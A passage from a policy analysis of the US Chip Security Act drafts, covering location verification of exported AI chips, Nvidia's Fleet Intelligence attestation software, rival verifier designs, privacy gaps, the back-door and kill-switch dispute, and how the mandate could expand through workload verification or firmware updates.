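The texts name only BIS as a recipient of these reports. If chips vanished from a data centre in Osaka, Japanese customs officers might be best placed to stop them at the port, but the texts don't require BIS to alert those officers. The texts also give owners no procedure for disputing a false failure, apart from the "reasonable time" that the June text allows for verifying or repairing the mechanism.

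### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, while Congress was negotiating, Nvidia announced its own software for monitoring large groups of its GPUs, which it called "opt-in" and "customer-installed". The company said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. The announcement was mostly about power use, overheating and failing parts. Nvidia made the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026.

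Nvidia's own description of the system can be set out in five steps:

1. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server.
2. The agent collects data on the GPUs, the server and the network, and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. For an integrity check, the agent obtains measurements from the GPU, which the GPU signs using certificates that depend on Nvidia's root of trust.
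4. The agent sends this signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The customer sees the results on a dashboard hosted by Nvidia. The checks run daily or on demand.

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, and customers can look at sample output before any data leaves their servers. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and can't change how a GPU is set up. Outsiders can inspect the code that runs on the customer's machine, but they can't see how Nvidia's cloud service handles the data.

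The integrity check shows that a chip is genuine and running approved firmware, but not where it is. Nvidia's posts of December 2025 and May 2026 mention location only when describing "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same site. Neither post explains how Nvidia would detect a customer that enrolled a server under the wrong site. In November 2026, the front page of Nvidia's documentation listed inventory, integrity and health monitoring, but not location.

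According to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware in December 2025, the software can estimate a GPU's location from the delay in communication between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. At the time, Nvidia had shown this only in confidence and had not formally confirmed it. If the description is right, Nvidia runs both the landmark servers and the attestation service.

Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Blackwell data-centre chips and the older Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200. The service supports attestation only on Vera Rubin and Blackwell. For an H100, it receives readings from software on the owner's server without signed evidence to back them, so a dishonest owner could more easily replace that software with a program that sends invented readings. Hopper chips can perform attestation outside Fleet Intelligence, so Nvidia might be able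 to add Hopper attestation to the service later.

Customers became less free to decline the software in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relied on Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region would have to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment was otherwise still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

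Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia extended the requirement on 30 November to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed how it will enforce these rules or what happens to a customer that breaks them.

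News reports differ on who does the verifying. TechRadar reports that Nvidia checks the hardware's identity and location during BIS inspections. According to *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language report in World Journal, operators run the checks and provide the results for BIS audits. The report adds that the tool doesn't automatically send data to Nvidia for the company to look for smugglers itself, although the data do go to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages. Both accounts could be true if operators decide when to run a check and Nvidia's system determines the result.

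The system's reach is still modest. Nvidia says it covers about 100,000 GPUs. That is about a ninth of the number of Nvidia and AMD chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a shell company that bought servers but never offered a cloud service might escape it.

### How a product can settle an open question

No law required any of this, but a company can do much to decide who controls the checks before officials write a rule. The Secretary must choose techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, and by then Fleet Intelligence will have been in use for months. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need only 10 more employees for the whole Act. Ten people could review results from Nvidia's system much more easily than build a rival network, agree on technical standards and persuade thousands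 of data centres to open their firewalls a second time.

If the final rule accepted Fleet Intelligence as it stands, Nvidia would hold the root key, sign the firmware and run the verifier for its own chips. The device keys would be the only part it did not control, assuming it kept no copies. Another government that later wanted its own server or signing key would have to persuade Nvidia to redesign a working product, or persuade the US government to require the redesign.

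This outcome isn't inevitable. The Act covers all American designers of advanced AI chips, so the Secretary might prefer one common standard to separate systems from Nvidia and AMD. The Secretary could also accept Fleet Intelligence on the condition that Nvidia allow other verifiers. That condition would be easier to impose at the start, when Nvidia wants official approval, than after hundreds of customers have built their procedures around the existing dashboard.

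### Four possible verifiers

Avellar and Grunewald's plan is close to the vendor's model. Manufacturers would write the firmware and set up the landmark servers, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to start a ping. They also consider verification by BIS itself and by independent, BIS-accredited auditors. A fourth option, drawn from the conditions for multilateral use, is to give several verifiers equal access to the chips. The table compares how much a second government could check independently under each option.

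| Who verifies | What a second government could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Signatures, if the vendor shares the replies | The keys, the times and the verdict |
| BIS | Signatures, if BIS shares the replies | The vendor's keys, and BIS's times and verdict |
| A licensed third party | Signatures and the auditor's methods, if the licence allows it | The vendor's keys and the auditor's times |
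| Several verifiers with equal access | Signatures and times, using its own server | The vendor's keys, unless it recorded them at import |

A vendor knows its chips best and already has the software, but it would be judging its own customers and could lose sales by being strict. Another government would have little reason to trust a company's unsupported word over that of the US government, which can at least sign an agreement and be held to it.

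If BIS verified chip locations, the seller wouldn't be the one judging the results, but the verification still wouldn't be independent of the United States. BIS would also struggle to do the work alone. Avellar and Grunewald describe its technology as outdated and its budget as relatively small, and they doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully solve the problem.

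A licensed third party could reduce that burden, but BIS has no system yet for accrediting auditors to do this. The auditor's independence would depend on the terms of the licence. If the exporter chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as with financial audits. An auditor that only BIS can accredit has a reason to please BIS. Two governments could each accredit the same auditor, so that either could stop relying on it if that government no longer trusted it.

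A separate company can also depend on the vendor in ways that aren't obvious from the outside. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service to attest a server with an Nvidia GPU, Intel checks its own processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which judges it. Intel then checks the certificate on Nvidia's answer and passes the answer on in its report to the customer. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel returns an error and no result.

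To avoid this, a licensed auditor would need to check the chip's certificates itself, hold its own copies of the reference values and time the replies on its own servers. The licence could also require the auditor to keep working for some period if the vendor withdrew its help.

Several verifiers with equal access would provide the most independent evidence. Each would have its own landmark server, and the chip would have to answer any server on an agreed list. If two governments put their servers in the same building, the fastest of 20 replies from the same chip should take nearly the same time to reach each server. A persistent difference of several milliseconds would suggest that one log was wrong or one connection was faulty.

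The parties would also need a rule for cases where the verifiers disagree. With two verifiers, if a chip must satisfy both, either can forge a failure, but forging a pass takes both. If satisfying one is enough, either can forge a pass. With three verifiers and a majority rule, no single verifier can forge a pass or a failure. A neutral third server is therefore valuable even when rivals run the other two, provided that its operator doesn't secretly side with one of them.

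This arrangement would cost more and require owners to open their firewalls to more outsiders. The money is a fairly small obstacle, since a second network of 100 servers would cost $2.5 million a year at IAPS's estimate of $25,000 per server. It is likely to be harder to agree on who may join the list of verifiers and to get manufacturers to support servers they don't control.

### Where foreign governments appear in the texts

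None of the texts would prevent such an arrangement, but the drafters evidently had a different role in mind for other countries. In the Senate bill's opening findings, allies and partners receive American computing power, get help guarding it and may qualify for larger shipments. The August 2025 amendment repeats this. Neither text names an ally as a verifier or gives allies a right to see the results.

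The June 2026 amendment omits those findings. It mentions allies only in an unrelated requirement for a Pentagon report on how China's rocket force uses American and allied semiconductor technology. Otherwise, it refers to other countries as places where chips may go, where export rules might become more flexible, or whose data laws the regulations must take into account.

The June amendment provides for attestations from any "entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable", which isn't limited to companies. Japan's economy ministry could therefore ask to attest for chips in Japan, perhaps after inspecting the data centres or running its own landmark server. The Secretary's power to verify chips in any appropriate manner would also allow BIS to accept the ministry's results.

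Japan would still have no right to this role, because the amendment contains no criteria for reliability and no procedure for applying or appealing. Information would also flow only from the ministry to Washington. The ministry could vouch for chips in Osaka, but if some of them later turned up in Malaysia, it would have to ask BIS what the record showed.

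## What do the bills protect, and is location verification a back door?

A record of where exported chips are would help investigators, but it would also interest the chip owners' competitors, hackers and hostile governments. The bills do little to protect that record, and their main confidentiality clause doesn't apply to the first round of location checks. Most of the public argument has been about whether the checks would amount to a back door, a way into a computer that its owner doesn't control. So far there is better evidence for the risk to location records than for the risk of a back door.

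### Confidentiality for later mechanisms only

The Senate bill of May 2025 directs the Secretary to require location verification within 180 days of enactment. Within a year, the Secretary must also assess whether chips need "secondary" mechanisms, and then has up to two years to require them.

The bill's only privacy clause requires the Secretary to "prioritize confidentiality" when implementing the secondary mechanisms. Companies could therefore be collecting chips' locations for two and a half years before this duty applied, and it would never apply if the Secretary decided that no secondary mechanisms were needed. The bill also doesn't define confidentiality or specify whether it covers the chip maker, the data centre or the data centre's customers.

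The August 2025 amendment requires the Secretary to prioritise "the mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risks". Adding cybersecurity was sensible, since a promise of confidentiality does little to protect the record if thieves can copy it. But the duty still covers only "enhancements", the drafters' new name for second-round mechanisms.

The June 2026 amendment keeps almost the same wording and the same limit, but it applies the duty earlier, when the Secretary is "assessing and developing" requirements for enhancements. That could lead to better designs, though the duty no longer clearly covers how the enhancements are implemented.

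All three texts order the Secretary to analyse whether a mechanism could introduce "new vulnerabilities" into chips, but only for second-round mechanisms. The first round would put location checks into use on a scale that nobody has tried, which is when unexpected flaws are likely to appear. The drafters may have thought these checks too simple to need such an analysis.

### Privacy experts and local data laws

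Some privacy language in the June amendment does apply to the first round. While assessing possible mechanisms, the Secretary must consult privacy experts, among others, and use the feedback to align the mechanisms with "best practices in security, privacy, and export compliance". A second clause repeats this for the rule itself, except that the Secretary only "should" consult. The amendment doesn't identify any best practices, so a company that thought the rule too intrusive would have little to hold the Secretary to.

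The amendment also applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which neither the Senate bill nor the August amendment mentions. That section bars the public release of information obtained through licensing, record-keeping and enforcement, unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. It should prevent a competitor from obtaining the chip record through a freedom-of-information request.

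In the proposed regulations, the Secretary must explain how the rules can work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, "providing flexibility if such laws require novel or flexible approaches". For example, if a country bars data centres from sending operating data abroad, a local company could run the landmark server, keep the timings inside the country and send BIS only a pass or a fail. Alternatively, the Secretary could accept on-site audits there instead of pings.

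This clause is useful, but it only allows flexibility about the method and doesn't exempt anyone from the mandate. Washington decides how much flexibility a law "requires", and the clause doesn't help governments that have no such law. It also doesn't exclude rivals, so if American companies sell covered chips to China under licence, the Secretary would have to consider Chinese data law too.

### What the drafters left out

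None of the three texts limits how long location data can be kept, so BIS could still have a record of a chip's location ten years after its owner scrapped it.

The bills also do not limit use of the data to export enforcement. Commerce officials could use the data to prepare for trade talks, for instance by looking up how heavily a country's companies depend on American chips. They could also pass it to an intelligence agency. Section 1761(h) restricts publication but does little to restrict use inside the government.

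The bills give no rights to the people using the chips either. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur stopped renting 200 chips a year ago, but BIS still lists it as their current end-user, and the chips then turn up in Shenzhen. The company has no right to learn that it is in the record, or to see or correct its entry. It might find out only when its next order for chips ran into problems.

The Secretary could add such protections in the final rule. The June amendment already requires the Secretary to seek public comments on how companies and officials should share information securely, which would be a natural place to start. But a later Secretary could remove the protections by changing the rule.

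### What one check reveals, and what a record adds up to

The result of a single location check isn't very sensitive. The risk comes from combining results, as the table shows.

| What the verifier learns | From one check | From regular checks on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A particular genuine chip is switched on | How many chips a customer has, and of which generation |
| Network address | Whose network the reply came through | Which data centres a customer uses |
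| Timing | The chip's maximum distance from the server | Which chips are probably together, and when they move |
| Operator | Who runs the site | Which customers rent from which cloud companies |

If the record showed a Japanese company with 4,000 chips in Osaka in January and 16,000 in June, a competitor who saw it would know that the company had quadrupled its stock, probably before the company announced anything. A saboteur who saw the record would also know which building to attack.

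An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that delay-based checks can confirm a chip's location "without sending any additional data". That is nearly right. The chip sends only its signed reply, but the reply travels over a network, so the server also obtains a network address and an arrival time.

The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, makes a stronger argument in an undated reply to the bill's critics. Data-centre operators already track each GPU's temperature and power use, and the power data could reveal when a company trains its models. The group argues that if companies accept this tracking for commercial reasons, they can accept a check that places a chip within about 50 miles.

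This comparison is fair for a single chip, but an operator's monitoring system covers only its own fleet, while the government's record could cover every exported AI chip from every American designer. Locating chips to within fifty miles could also narrow down which data center holds a large cluster. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes Kyoto and Kobe, but probably few buildings with enough power for 16,000 GPUs.

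The group also says that location data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". The 2025 reporting duty does work that way, but the Secretary would also have the power to keep a record and demand the information for it. Whether the data stayed with companies would therefore depend on how BIS used those powers.

### A stored coordinate or a signed yes

A mechanism could meet the June amendment's main requirement with much less data than the record would hold, because it only has to help establish whether someone has diverted a chip to a listed destination of concern. For example, it could check a chip in Kuala Lumpur in two ways.

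In the first, BIS stores the data centre's coordinates, 3.14° N, 101.69° E, with the chip's identity, the owner's name and the date. Two decimal places narrow the position to about 1.2 of the Earth's roughly 510 million square kilometres, or one patch in roughly 400 million. Specifying that patch would take about 29 yes-or-no answers, since 2^29 is about 537 million.

In the second, the verifier answers only one question: is this chip outside the listed countries?

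1. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a fresh random number and receives its signed reply 6 ms later.
2. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip can be at most 900 km away. No listed country is that close. Myanmar, for example, is about 1,100 km from Singapore at its nearest point.
3. The verifier signs a short statement with the chip's identity, the date and the answer "yes".
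4. The verifier sends the statement to BIS and deletes the timing and the network address.

The cut-off has to be low enough to rule out every place on the list. The 12 ms reply in the earlier example was quick enough to rule out Shenzhen, but it wouldn't rule out Myanmar.

Thieves who stole these signed statements would learn only that the chips were outside the listed countries on certain dates, whereas stored coordinates would show them where each chip was. The difference is smaller for BIS, because the export licence, where there is one, already records where the chips were supposed to go. Using signed statements instead of coordinates therefore protects the owner mainly against hackers and other governments.

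It also gives investigators less evidence. If the chip later went missing, they would have no history of its movements, and they couldn't recheck the verifier's calculations once the verifier had deleted the timing data. A compromise would be to keep the raw measurements for 30 days, under the owner's control, in case of a dispute.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a location if the verifier can keep changing the question. Suppose it asks whether the chip is outside the listed countries, then asks again with Malaysia added to the list. A yes followed by a no would point to Malaysia. With enough well-placed servers, eight questions could pick out one country from about 200, because each answer can halve the number of possible countries and 2^8 is 256. The June amendment lets the Secretary add "any other country" to the list and sets no criteria for doing so. A privacy rule would therefore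 have to specify the question as well as the form of the answer.

The June mandate is clearly better than the 2025 texts at limiting disclosure, because a simple yes from the mechanism, without an address, would satisfy it. But the Secretary's power to keep a record undoes most of that improvement, since the Secretary could still demand the address from the data centre.

### How the back-door dispute began

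The first detailed objection was about chips used in the United States. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes back doors in encryption, published an undated critique of the May 2025 bills. It argued that manufacturers would also sell chips with the location-verification mechanism in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive government and military systems. It also warned that the mechanism could become "the entry point for an attack" that disabled them.

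On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In a statement translated by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location capabilities". It claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Citing China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, it told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting materials.

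Nvidia immediately denied the charge. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that the company had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" its chips. The denial covers access and control, but not finding out where a chip is.

The next day, CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quoted Chinese commentators on Beijing's "zero tolerance" for chips with back doors. One of them, Pan Helin, sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry. He defended the summons as normal international practice, but spoke of what would follow "if" the chips really had such risks.

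Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then answered at length in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported on 6 August. The post also responded to some policymakers in Washington who wanted hardware controls that could disable GPUs remotely. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," Reber wrote. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

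Chinese officials had meanwhile been telling companies to avoid the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relied on anonymous sources, reports that the notices most strongly discouraged using the chip for government or national security work. Security may not have been the only motive, since Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the regulator had used the American proposals as grounds for suspicion before Congress voted on any of them.

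The CAIS Action Fund quoted Reber's post in its reply and wrote that, like Nvidia, it does not want back doors, kill switches or spyware in Nvidia's chips. It added that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. This overstates the Act, because the rule of construction provides only that the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch.

### Is a location ping a back door?

Whether a location check is a back door depends more on what the access allows and whether the owner controls it than on whether it is secret. The CAIS Action Fund defines a back door as "hidden, undocumented system access", which excludes a publicly announced location check. That definition is too narrow, because it would also exclude the Clipper chip, both sides' favourite comparison. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way for the government to listen.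 The government announced that access openly, and almost everyone, including the CAIS Action Fund, still calls it a back door.

On that test, a ping is much milder than Clipper. The chip signs a random number and sends it back, which doesn't let the verifier read files, see what model the chip is training or give the chip other instructions. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think designers can build location checks without compromising a chip's integrity or its users' confidentiality. A careless designer could still compromise either one.

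The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is right that any new software can have flaws, and that old chips may keep running a flawed version for years. An attacker could also find out where thousands of chips were by breaking into the verifier's database, without hacking the chips themselves. These concerns are reasonable, though nobody has publicly demonstrated either attack on a GPU location system. Pings are occasional signed messages that need no new parts and very little computing, so the Center's predictions of extra components, higher power use and slower chips don't fit them well.

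The Clipper comparison is also looser than the Center suggests. In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could keep Clipper's encryption while shutting the government out. The Center instead says the flaw he found allowed "unauthorized access" through the back door. His discovery is a better warning about smugglers who fool a location check than about hackers who exploit one.

The Center's best point is that the less a location check tells officials, the more reason they have to collect other information about the chip's owner. A chip in a Singapore server might belong to Google, Microsoft, or a Chinese shell company, and location alone can't distinguish between them. Officials would also need to know who was using the chip.

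Reber's post doesn't attack location checks. The closest it comes to discussing them is a mention of the "find my phone" feature, which he calls acceptable because it is optional and under the user's control. Nvidia's location software began on those terms, as an optional download. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Those customers will know about the software, but they could lose their supply of Nvidia's chips if they refuse it. By Reber's standard, the requirement is harder to defend than the optional download.

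### Is there a remote off switch?

Shutting down a chip remotely requires a built-in function that disables it on command, and a location ping doesn't provide one.

The fear of a back door had some basis in the May 2025 text. The Senate bill told the Secretary to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to require any secondary mechanism that seemed appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. But the bill made that only a possible result of the study, and the August 2025 amendment removed those methods from the study.

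Reber's arguments are strongest against a built-in off switch. Nvidia's GPUs run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, and a hacker who gained control of the switch could stop many of them at once. His arguments are not a reason to reject a location check that can't shut chips down.

The Chinese regulator's claim about location tracking has more support than its claim about remote shutdown. The location claim was partly right. Nvidia had location software by December 2025, but was still exploring how to support the H20's generation of chips. For remote shutdown, the regulator relied on unnamed American experts and published no test of the H20. Nvidia has consistently denied that the function exists.

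A government that distrusts the company can't rely on its denial. Reber himself wrote that product security needs "independent validation", and the June amendment would do more for inspectability if it required such validation of the ping software. The CAIS Action Fund describes the process as transparent partly because the Secretary would send Congress unclassified reports. But those reports could have classified annexes, and they wouldn't give engineers in Tokyo or Beijing a way to test the chips.

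Publishing the ping software would let Chinese engineers confirm that it only signs a number and sends it back. They would still not know whether another part of the chip could accept a command to stop working, which was the more serious half of their regulator's complaint.

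## Could the mandate grow beyond location?

A government that accepted location checks would also want to know what Washington could add to them later. The May 2025 bills would have let the Secretary of Commerce add almost anything. Later drafts removed the most intrusive options and made expansion optional, but the Secretary would still decide whether to expand the mandate.

### The second stage in the May 2025 bills

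Both bills put location verification first and left further mechanisms to a second stage. The Secretary would assess within a year of enactment which further mechanisms, if any, chips should have, and send Congress the results with a timetable. The Secretary would have two years after the assessment to require any that seemed appropriate.

These "secondary" mechanisms could have been far more demanding than the location checks. The Senate bill directed the Secretary to examine ways to stop people from tampering with chips, "workload verification methods", ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and any other method that might prevent unauthorised use. Rather than switching off an illegally acquired chip, the manufacturer might limit how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so that its new owner could run small programs but would struggle to train a large model.

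Three of the assessment's four aims concerned export enforcement: improving compliance with the Export Control Reform Act, preventing unauthorised use of chips, and monitoring smuggling intermediaries. The fourth was "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate.

That aim would have allowed mechanisms unrelated to smuggling. In a trade dispute, for example, a Secretary might have wanted to know how heavily another country's ministries were using their American chips. A report on those workloads would have served a foreign policy objective even if every chip was with its licensed owner and where its licence required.

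The Senate bill required the Secretary of Commerce to coordinate the assessment with the Secretary of Defense, while the House bill left it to Commerce. Coordination made technical sense because the Pentagon has more experience with well-funded attackers, but it would also have given foreign governments more reason to suspect that the new mechanisms served a military purpose.

Both bills also required an estimate of the cost of defeating each method at scale, and the later texts kept this requirement. The estimate could be one of the most useful parts of the assessment. If bypassing a check cost $1,000 per chip, and smugglers could sell each chip for $10,000 more than they paid, the check would do little to stop them.

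### What is workload verification?

The bills don't define workload verification, but it generally means confirming what a chip or group of chips has been computing. Some methods rely on indirect signs, such as power use and the traffic between chips, which can help distinguish training a model from answering users' questions. A more exact method needs the developer to declare a training run and keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The verifier picks some of those intervals at random, repeats the computation from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeated 60 of them, the chance of missing every false one would be about 0.95^60, or less than 5 per cent. The verifier would also have to allow for small rounding differences, which occur even when nothing has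 been falsified.

Counting chips is enough to enforce a limit on AI training only when a site has too few chips to exceed the limit. For larger sites, an agreement might need workload verification. Suppose an agreement banned training any model with more than 10^26 operations. A site with 20,000 H100s could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The operator could comply by training two models with about 8 × 10^25 operations each, or break the limit by using the whole amount to train one model. The chips would give a landmark server the same replies in both cases.

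American export controls have a similar gap. BIS's rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, depends partly on how much computing a data centre provides and to whom. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters anywhere need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide remote computing above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

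If a data centre in Osaka rented 700 H100s to a Chinese company and later increased that to 800, it would cross the threshold without moving any chips, so location checks wouldn't detect the change. Workload verification would help only partly, because it could show what the chips had computed but not necessarily who the customer was.

### What the later drafts removed

The July 2025 draft was the first to narrow the mandate. It removed workload verification and the modification of illegally acquired chips from the list of methods to examine. It also changed "secondary requirements", which could involve entirely new mechanisms, to "enhancements", which improve an existing one. The August 2025 amendment confirms these changes.

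| Text | Aims of the second stage | Methods the Secretary must examine | What follows if the Secretary finds a suitable mechanism | Latest date for a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | Export enforcement and any national security or foreign policy objective | Tamper protection, workload verification, modifying illegally acquired chips, and any other method against unauthorised use | The Secretary "shall" require it | 3 years after enactment |
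| August 2025 amendment | Export enforcement and any national security or foreign policy objective | Tamper protection and any other method against unauthorised use | The Secretary "shall" require it and must develop incentives | 4 years after enactment |
| June 2026 amendment | Export enforcement, US technology leadership, orderly implementation and a response to industry feedback | Tamper protection and any other method against unauthorised use | The Secretary "may" require it and must develop incentives | 4 years after enactment, or 7 if later assessments count |

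The latest date is the deadline for the assessment plus two years for implementation. That comes to three years under the May 2025 bills (1 + 2) and four under the August amendment (2 + 2). The August amendment appears to contain a drafting error, because the report on the assessment is due a year before the assessment itself. If the Secretary finished the assessment in time for the report, the limit under the amendment would also be three years.

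The June 2026 amendment requires an assessment within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. If only the first assessment can lead to a requirement, the limit is four years after enactment, the same figure Rehman reached for the House committee's March text. If every assessment starts its own two-year period, the limit is seven years, because the last assessment is due five years after enactment. For an Act signed in December 2026, the limit would be December 2029 under the May 2025 timetable, December 2030 under the August timetable, and either December 2030 or December 2033 under the June timetable.

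### From "shall" to "may"

"Shall" applied only after the Secretary had decided that a mechanism was appropriate, so a Secretary who wanted no second stage could have decided that no mechanism was appropriate. The August amendment was slightly stricter, since the duty applied once the Secretary identified an enhancement. Under the June amendment, the Secretary could find an enhancement appropriate, tell Congress so, and still not require it.

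The change from "shall" to "may" also affects how to read the two-year limit. With "shall", the limit is a deadline for requiring the enhancements. Under the June amendment, the Secretary "may, not later than two years after" completing an assessment, require them, so the limit reads more like the end of a period in which the Secretary has the power to act. A Secretary who did not act in that period would arguably have to wait for the next assessment. After the last such period, the Act would give no further power to add enhancements, although the Secretary would keep any powers under other laws.

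An expiry date would be a useful protection for a foreign government, but a single phrase is the only basis for inferring that one exists. The drafters may have replaced one verb without considering the effect on the rest of the sentence. Stating that the power ends on a particular date would be clearer.

The March committee text, as Rehman quotes it, and the June amendment both use "may" and the same two-year period. The unpublished final text probably does too, if the negotiators changed as little as Eastland's sources said and did not work from different wording in the Senate's defence bill.

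### Who wanted a narrower second stage?

No public record shows who asked for workload verification to be removed. The July 2025 draft dates from the same month as the letter from the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet. The association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Both objections, as reported, are about tracking, which stayed in the bill.

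The evidence of opposition is better for the provision on modifying illegally acquired chips, which prompted the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning about kill switches. But that critique is undated, so it may have appeared after the drafters had decided to remove the provision.

Ripon Advance reported after the committee vote that Huizenga credited technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry with improving the bill. The June amendment makes responding to "industry feedback" one of the aims of the second stage. Companies therefore clearly influenced the text, but this doesn't show that they asked for this deletion.

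### How much room for expansion is left?

The June amendment lists fewer aims but leaves room for the mandate to expand. The Secretary must still study "any other method" that might prevent unauthorised use, access or exploitation, which could include workload verification. The Secretary may also require "additional mechanisms" as well as enhanced ones.

One of the remaining aims is to improve compliance with the Export Control Reform Act. BIS writes its export rules under that Act, so every new rule adds to what compliance requires. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, a Secretary could argue that exporters can't fully comply without knowing how a data centre uses its chips. So the mandate could expand without any change to the Chip Security Act.

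The first-stage assessment also extends beyond location, because the Secretary must look for mechanisms that show whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Osaka over the internet hasn't diverted it but may have accessed it illegally. The requirement that follows the assessment covers only diversion, so the drafters either chose to leave out access or overlooked the difference.

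The Secretary would be stretching the text by using these phrases to require full workload verification, because the second-stage assessment is meant to find ways to "improve" the first-stage mechanisms, which detect diversion. A modest usage report would be easier to defend. It might show how many of a site's chips were active in a given month, which would also help detect missing chips.

### Faster licences as a reward

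Under the July and August 2025 drafts, the Secretary would have had to encourage companies to adopt enhancements before requiring them. One incentive was faster licensing for chips with the enhancements. The June amendment keeps the duty to develop incentives and extends it to the first-stage mechanisms. It doesn't mention faster licensing, but the Secretary could still offer it.

Countries might also benefit, because under every version the Secretary would submit any recommendations for allowing more flexibility in where chips with these mechanisms may go. In the 2025 texts, these recommendations were due after two years and concerned chips with second-stage mechanisms. Under the June amendment, the first are due after 210 days and concern chips with first-stage mechanisms, so a country could gain from location checks alone. But the Secretary doesn't have to recommend anything, and BIS would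 have to change its rules before any country benefited.

These rewards have become more valuable since November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. It also abolished the Data Center Validated End User authorisation for approved foreign operators. A new arrangement based on location checks could replace that authorisation.

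CBO expects the Act to lead BIS to deny more licences. This seems to contradict the sponsors' argument that better checks would allow larger and quicker shipments. Both could happen if BIS refused doubtful buyers more often and approved trusted ones more readily, but CBO doesn't predict easier approvals for trusted buyers.

Incentives are more voluntary than a mandate, because a buyer can refuse an enhancement and accept a slower licence. The longer the delay, the less free that choice is. If a licence took three weeks with usage reporting and nine months without it, a cloud company competing to offer the newest chips would have little real choice.

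### What firmware could add later

If chip makers met the first requirement with firmware, they could add a good deal more through updates. An update could make a chip respond more often, or respond to servers that weren't on the original list. It could also make the chip sign readings it already takes, such as its power use or how busy it is. If 20,000 chips reported being busy for 90 days, a verifier would know that the site could have completed a large training run, but not whether it had, because answering users' questions could keep the chips just as busy.

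An update could keep a chip from working until it responds to a landmark server, and the rules of construction don't forbid this.

Firmware can't add hardware that a chip lacks, such as a tamper-proof enclosure, a second processor to check the first, or a circuit that counts operations. It also can't make up for a stolen device key, which a thief could use to sign false workload reports as easily as false replies to a landmark server.

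In the June amendment, the limit on hardware changes applies only to a "location verification mechanism" that needs physical changes. A tamper-proof enclosure that protected a chip's key might count as part of such a mechanism, but a circuit that counted operations would not. The Secretary could therefore try to require new hardware in the second stage, though manufacturers would probably object.

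New hardware would arrive too late for chips already sold. Suppose the first rule took effect in December 2027, a hardware requirement followed in December 2030, and American companies exported a million data-centre chips a year. Three million chips would then go abroad without the new hardware. A later agreement on training would have to cover them by other means, such as inspections or sensors outside the chip.

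A firmware update can add a function faster than a hardware change can, and that speed is its main disadvantage for other governments. Whoever holds the firmware-signing key can send a new function to chips that are already abroad. A hardware change would at least give a government time to object, because it would affect only chips that its companies had not yet bought.

### Is a narrower mandate better for other governments?

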